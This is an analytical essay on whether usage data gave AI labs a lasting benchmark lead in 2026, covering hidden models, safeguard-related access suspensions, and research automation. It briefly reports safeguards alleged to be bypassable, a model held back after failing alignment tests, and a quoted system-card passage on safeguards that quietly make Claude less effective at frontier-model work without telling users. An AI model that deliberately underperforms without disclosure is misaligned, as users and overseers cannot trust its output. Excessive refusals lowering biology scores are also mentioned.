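OpenAI's 5.8-point lead on the ECI in April was the largest of the year, but also the most misleading, because Anthropic had a stronger model that the public couldn't use. That month Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to do so. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

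The size of the hidden lead can only be guessed. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5 by mid-February, when it may have finished training Mythos, it would have been about 6 points ahead of OpenAI's released models at first, 4 points ahead from early March, and less than a point ahead once GPT-5.5 Pro came out. This estimate is generous to Anthropic, which had until June to improve the model. It also compares Anthropic's private model with OpenAI's public ones, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it.

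Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards for general use, came out on June 9. Within weeks, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the US government, which was concerned that people could get round the safeguards. Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Towards AI's *TAI #209* reports that Anthropic argued that a narrow method had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, that thousands of hours of testing had found no general way past the safeguards, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same work without bypassing any safeguards. It also reports that the National Security Agency had reportedly judged that users could remove some of the safeguards.

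*GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that OpenAI also held back a model that month, agreeing to a US demand to withhold GPT-5.6 from the public. It describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the controls on Mythos but didn't mention Fable 5. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, with a blog post listing benchmarks on which Sol had beaten Fable.

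For part of June, nobody outside Anthropic could use the highest-ranked model on the ECI. It makes sense not to count a model as released while access is suspended, and by that rule GPT-5.5 Pro regained first place during the suspension. The rule matters more for measuring how long a lead lasted than for judging what a lab can build.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even while Fable 5 was on sale, its safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have scored 20 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, the index understated its performance by about 1.6 points, more than Anthropic's lead at the time. The effect was probably smaller for Fable 5.1, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that other models produced only about 4% of its output.

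OpenAI's shelved model had a clearer effect on the rankings. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in late October, it listed the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but OpenAI's top entry was still GPT-6 Astra, with 57. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored halfway between that and GPT-6.2 Astra's 62, OpenAI would have been a point or two ahead of Opus 5.5 instead of a point behind.

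### What a delay does to the flywheel

When the public can't use a lab's newest model, the lab still collects records from its older ones. While Fable 5 was unavailable, programmers kept using Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, so Anthropic lost only what it would have learned from the harder jobs people would have given Fable. That loss could still matter to a lab that relies on user feedback to improve its models, because fresh records from the current model are the most useful.

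The earlier estimate in months suggests how much learning a lab might lose by delaying a release. Suppose one more month with a new model in public use would give the lab a third more useful usage data, and usage makes up 30% of its relevant data. The total would then grow by 10%, which is worth less than two days of progress with the middle values (0.1 × log₂(1.1) × 4 months ≈ 0.06 months). Even if this is too low by a factor of five, a month's delay would set the lab back about a week in learning, compared with a month in the public rankings.

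A limited release falls somewhere in between. The Glasswing partners were few, but they did expert work that ordinary users rarely do, and someone can usually check whether a reported vulnerability is real. Their sessions could each be worth far more than an ordinary coding session, although it isn't clear that Anthropic was allowed to train on them.

A lab that releases a model a month early gets feedback worth perhaps a few days of lead, but it also lets rivals start distilling the model a month sooner. By these estimates, a lab that cared only about its technical lead would keep its best model private for longer and use it internally.

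Labs release early anyway because they need customers, who may not wait. Several business leaders told Axios in the spring that technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*). A lab that releases a model two months late could therefore lose users as well as two months of feedback, and with fewer users it would keep collecting less data after the release. This is probably the main way a delay could harm a flywheel, but many customers would have to leave, and few of the companies that restricted Fable left Anthropic altogether.

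### Whether any lab passed the three tests

Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index with 25 days left in the year. The lead passed between labs five times from January to November 9, ignoring ties and the briefest changes, so each lead lasted about two months on average. If the chance of losing the lead is the same every day, Anthropic has about a 66% chance of still being first on December 31. The real chance is probably nearer 75%, since OpenAI and Google have both just released models and OpenAI's last three gaps between top models were eight to eleven weeks. Google is the bigger threat because it released Neon only three weeks after Carbon. On the ECI, the contest is between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a new record on December 31 would have to reach about 170 to keep up with Epoch AI's trend.

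No lab has passed the test for a substantial lead in 2026, and none can before the year ends. The lead must last 90 days, so it had to begin by early October, and Anthropic's current lead began on November 9. That lead could reach 90 days in February, but its size is a month and a half or less, about half of what the test requires.

OpenAI came closest to passing on the ECI, between March 5 and June 9. Its lead was at least 3.6 points for those 96 days, except for one week in April when Opus 4.7 cut it to 2.6. OpenAI's lead in the autumn of 2025 came about as close. Measured by Epoch AI's long-run pace of 14 points a year, OpenAI failed only because of that one week in April. But the best models were improving by about 18 points a year at the time, and by that standard the lead was large enough for only 35 days. OpenAI would also have failed on the second index, Artificial Analysis, because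 Google led it for most of March and April. This near miss does little to support the case for a flywheel, since Anthropic's coding agent had the most momentum that spring.

Anthropic's lead shrank over its first full round of releases, from 5 points on November 9 to 3 points once OpenAI and Google had both released models. Comparing the ends of successive rounds is more favorable to Anthropic, which was a point behind in late October, after Carbon, and 3 points ahead after Neon. That would count as one of the two increases that the test for a widening lead requires. For the second, both rivals would have to release new top models in December and Anthropic would have to finish further ahead than it is now, which is very unlikely in three and a half weeks.

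Anthropic's summer lead on version 4.1.1 doesn't pass either. It grew from 1 point to 5, but Google released no large model in those months, so the round of releases was never completed, and OpenAI caught up when the tests changed.

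## Testing whether data caused a lead

No lab had a substantial or widening lead in 2026, but Anthropic caught up with OpenAI between late 2025 and the summer, and by September it was ahead in coding. Data from Claude Code's users may have caused these gains, but so may several other things that changed over the same months.

### What else could put a lab ahead

Computing power lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments. Research automation lets its staff do more work. A new training method can produce a sudden jump, as OpenAI's reasoning models did in 2024. Some labs also have better researchers or keep them longer.

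| Possible cause | Where gains should appear | When they should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Mostly in the work that the lab's users do | A few months after usage rises |
| Computing power | Nearly everywhere, including exam questions and mathematics | After a larger training run |
| Research automation | Nearly everywhere | After the lab's own staff get a stronger model, even if the public doesn't |
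| Better methods | Wherever the method applies | At irregular times, until rivals learn the method |
| Staff | Wherever the team works | After key people join or leave |

If usage data is the main cause, four things should be true:

1. A lab's gains are largest in the work where it has the most users.
2. Labs with more usable data improve faster.
3. Improvement follows a rise in usage, after a plausible delay for training.
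4. The gains also appear on private tests, which labs can't have trained on.

The data explanation is weaker if a lab improves most in subjects its users seldom ask about, if labs with little user data keep pace, if the lab's performance jumps before its user base grows, or if its gains disappear on private tests.

Failing one of these tests is usually stronger evidence than passing it, because other explanations predict some of the same results. A lab that cares most about coding will probably lead in coding anyway. Suppose such a lead has an 80% chance of appearing if usage data is the main cause and a 60% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out giving the data explanation a 25% chance would raise that to 31% if the lead appears and lower it to 14% if it doesn't.

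### How Codex approached Claude Code

Anthropic was good at coding before it had a coding agent. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported, apparently in late 2024, that OpenAI's leaders were shocked to find Anthropic's model ahead at automating programming on OpenAI's own tests. Claude Code didn't launch until February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. So at first the good model attracted users, and a coding lead alone can't show that those users then improved the model.

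That early advantage didn't last. The Information reported that developers approved 74.3% of the pull requests (proposed changes to code) from Codex and 73.7% of those from Claude Code, based on data on more than 300,000 pull requests collected by Modu, a startup that gives developers access to several coding agents. The figures probably date from autumn 2025, before the rush to Claude Code, so they don't show how the two agents compared in 2026. The 0.6-point gap also means little, because developers chose which agent to give each job, and an agent that got harder jobs would have a lower approval rate.

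The two labs were still close in March 2026. Mercor (2026) tested models on building systems out of several services and on tracing failures in running software. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 41.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.5%.

| Date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's internal coding tests | Ahead | Behind |
| Probably autumn 2025 | Modu's approval rate | 73.7% | 74.3% |
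| March 2026 | Mercor's software test | 40.5% | 41.5% |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's software-engineering index | 167 | 164 |

The timing is probably the best evidence for the data explanation. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking individuals for permission to train on their sessions. Companies rushed to adopt Claude Code that winter, and by September 2026 Anthropic had a clear lead in coding. The delay is about right, since SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 three months after it began working with Cursor.

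But Anthropic's biggest jump came too early for data from the rush to have caused it. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had started improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the calculation splits the record. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it had at most about ten weeks of sessions from the rush, and the model could have learned from only the earliest ones.

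Anthropic interviewed the people behind the jump and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI models. This is the most direct account any lab gave of a jump in 2026, though Anthropic says it can't publish the supporting details. The account doesn't rule out usage data, since the advance could have been a better way to learn from users, but it suggests that the method mattered more than a sudden increase in usage records.

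Data from the winter rush should have had more effect on the models Anthropic released over the summer. On the company's index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June, Opus 5 scored 160.7 in July and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 around the start of September, a pace of about 11 points a year. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making later progress faster. METR's faster estimate of 29 points a year is probably due in part to the same jump, which steepens any line fitted through it.

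Those summer scores show no large boost from the new users, but they could easily include a small one, because the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169.

### OpenAI gained users and improved elsewhere

Use of Codex grew rapidly over the summer. If usage data mattered a lot, OpenAI's next models should have improved most at coding.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the main Artificial Analysis index but no higher on the coding-agent index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on the coding-agent index, and Artificial Analysis traced most of the drop to a test on which Sol was more likely to omit key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra's strengths were in science, where it led a test of research workflows. Training may have finished too soon to include much of the new user data, so these results are stronger evidence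 against the data improving models quickly than against it improving them slowly.

SemiAnalysis's GDPx comparison, published on November 26, found much the same pattern. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains:

- software engineering, chip design and hardware design
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- biology and materials science
- cybersecurity, AI alignment and AI self-improvement

Fourteen specialised data companies helped write the tasks, which are very hard. Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch on November 1, scored 12%.

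GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was fifth with 10.9%. Yet Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering, the domain where Codex should have given OpenAI the most useful records. This counts against the data explanation for OpenAI. The explanation fits Anthropic somewhat better, since a lab with a strong coding product and good coding data should find it easier to stay ahead in that domain.

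GDPx is too small to show whether data caused a lead. Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.2 equals about six tasks. The average domain has only 19 tasks, so one task moves a domain score by about 5 points. Refusals also affect the results. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more of the work.

They also describe OpenAI's latest models as extremely unpleasant to work with, and blame very heavy RL combined with poor examples for the models to imitate. Meta's experiments suggest that a model's manner is one of the easiest things to improve with user feedback, and OpenAI has more than a billion users. Either OpenAI gave its users' feedback little weight, which would make sense after the flattery episode, or having a lot of it didn't help much.

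### Whether more data meant faster improvement

Google is the clearest case against a simple link between users and progress. Pichai and Hassabis report in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, but Google went from February to October without a new large model at the top of the rankings. Its problems seem to have been partly organisational. In August, Fortune (2026) cited an engineer who said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and quoted someone who saw "a big internal debacle". Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October, nobody attributed this to a surge in users.

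Someone who believes in the flywheel could reply that a chat app yields few useful records, and that Anthropic improved faster than OpenAI because a model learns more from coding sessions. That may be right, but nobody outside the labs knows how many sessions each lab can train on. Even if the ranking by data matched the ranking by speed of improvement, it would be weak evidence, because two rankings of three labs have a one-in-six chance of matching at random.

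Anthropic's 5-point overall lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared in September, when Artificial Analysis changed its tests and used more private material. Anthropic still led in coding in October, when Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode, a private test. So its coding advantage probably doesn't come only from training for well-known benchmarks. But a larger training run or a better method would also raise scores on private tests, so this result doesn't favour data over those causes.

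### What mathematics shows

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Its result shows whether a finished proof is right, so a lab can use it to run RL on mathematics without user feedback.

Labs made some of their most impressive progress of the year in this or a similar way. According to Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from a model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". In 30 hours of prerelease testing, Fable 5.2 rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also credits the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics.

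Rapid progress therefore doesn't imply that a lab has good usage data. User feedback could still help with work that a machine can't fully check, including software, since a program can pass its tests and still be badly written. Anthropic reports that METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong at tasks with "clear, continuous success metrics" and below expert level at research judgement. If millions of sessions with professionals were teaching Claude judgement, we might expect that gap to have closed more by September. The findings fit better with models improving mainly at tasks a machine can score.

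Mathematics is the most useful comparison group, because computing power and research automation should help there about as much as they help in coding. Suppose Claude gains 8 points in coding and 6 in mathematics over some period, while GPT gains 5 and 6. Claude's gain in coding relative to mathematics is then 3 points larger than GPT's ((8 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 3). Computing power and research automation don't explain those 3 points, but a deliberate focus on coding might.

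The closest real figures are from September, when Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 3 points on Epoch AI's software index and trailed it by 2 points overall. Anthropic's relative position was therefore 5 points better in coding than overall. But figures from a single month can't show whether that difference grew as Claude Code gained users, and Anthropic was already stronger at coding in 2024.

### Research automation

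Research automation is the strongest rival explanation, especially because a lab can often use its best model months before anyone else. The labs have published fairly detailed figures on research automation.

OpenAI's figures are the most specific. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

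These numbers don't mean that research went three or four times as fast. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, which would by itself allow more experiments. Agents did very little high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, made a stronger claim on September 5, two days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a post that Liberty quotes, he wrote that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He added that productivity had risen so much that his team would ship some features at OpenAI's autumn developer event instead of in mid-2027. Sottiaux was promoting a new model, and he was talking about products, which are easier to speed up than training better models. Still, he leads a product with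 millions of users, and he named private access to a model, not those users' data, as probably the main advantage.

Anthropic has similar evidence. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the true gain.

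Anthropic also had a stronger model that it used only internally. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Data from a private model could replace some of the data that users would otherwise supply.

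The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that one complex code migration went six times faster than a year before. In May, Hassabis said "soft self-improvement" was happening across the leading labs, meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). Yet Google was behind for most of the year, so neither a high share of AI-written code nor a large user base is enough to put a lab ahead.

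The effect on overall progress can be roughly calculated. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, each one's output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. After allowing for wordier and less useful code, Kwa settles on about 2.5 times. Research also needs computing power, so Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

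speed of progress = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, 2.5 times the output gives 1.66 times the speed. Anthropic's estimate is also below 2, and the company says that using AI internally has been a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress. Some outsiders don't accept its account. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titles a section on the company's treatment of automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

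Since all the labs use agents, a lead depends on how much more one lab gains from them than its rivals do. Suppose a private model multiplies researchers' output by 2.5 at one lab, while the best public model doubles it at a rival. The first lab would then progress about 13% faster (1.25^0.55 ≈ 1.13). At that rate, Anthropic would have gained about 15 days over the 114 days it may have had Mythos before releasing Fable. The middle estimate for the effect of usage data was about 8 days.

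Liberty asks whether such a private lead compounds faster than it spreads. On these assumptions, a lab that always had a model this much better in reserve would gain about seven weeks a year, which is a lot but less than three months. Rivals can narrow the gap by paying for the public model, although the leader may limit what they get out of it. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* quotes a passage from the Fable 5 system card that describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier models, without the user being told.

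Research automation doesn't fit all the evidence either. Anthropic's staff had Mythos from early in the year, but the company's own index showed no further acceleration in its models over the summer. Anthropic also attributes its largest jump to human research. The main reason to favor automation over data is that automation has larger measured effects inside the labs. It can also explain broad gains in science and mathematics that user feedback can't easily explain.

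### What would separate the causes

Comparing three labs gives only two independent gaps, too few to measure the effects of five causes. Adding more releases from each lab helps somewhat, but the effects are still hard to separate because a successful coding product strengthens several of the causes at once.

Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether its staff's Claude Code sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Each session got research done and also left a graded record that Anthropic could train on, so even the company might struggle to say how much of its progress came from the research and how much from the records.

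The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once with usage data and once without. If nothing replaces the data in the second version, the comparison shows how much the data adds. If the lab spends the same money on purchased tasks instead, the comparison shows how far behind a rival without users would be, which is what matters for the flywheel. Training further versions with a tenth or a third of the data would show how quickly the returns diminish.

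The tests would have to be larger than GDPx, which has 206 tasks. If usage data raised the success rate from 60% to 62%, the lab would need about 9,300 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

A lab could test research automation by giving a new internal model to half its research teams, chosen at random, while the rest kept the best public model. A randomised trial that took AI away altogether wouldn't be practical because, as Kwa notes, METR has found that developers now like using it too much. A trial comparing two good models should be easier to arrange.

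Some disclosures would cost the labs much less than an experiment:

- the share of training tasks that came from users, and how old those records were
- the share of sessions that users and customers allow the lab to train on
- the dates when each model finished training and when staff started using it
- the computing power behind each training run

Better surveys would help too. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic keeps many of its leading indicators of research acceleration secret, including those in its August report.

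Changes in who shares data could also provide a natural experiment. GitHub, for example, decided to train on individual Copilot users' data but not on enterprises' repositories. If Copilot's suggestions have since improved more in the programming languages that individuals favour than in those common in large companies, the new data is the likely reason. GitHub could check this with records it already has.

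The data explanation failed this test in November, but the surge in Codex use makes it possible to repeat the test. OpenAI will probably release models trained on those sessions by the spring of 2027. The explanation will pass if OpenAI's coding scores then rise faster than both its science scores and Anthropic's coding scores.
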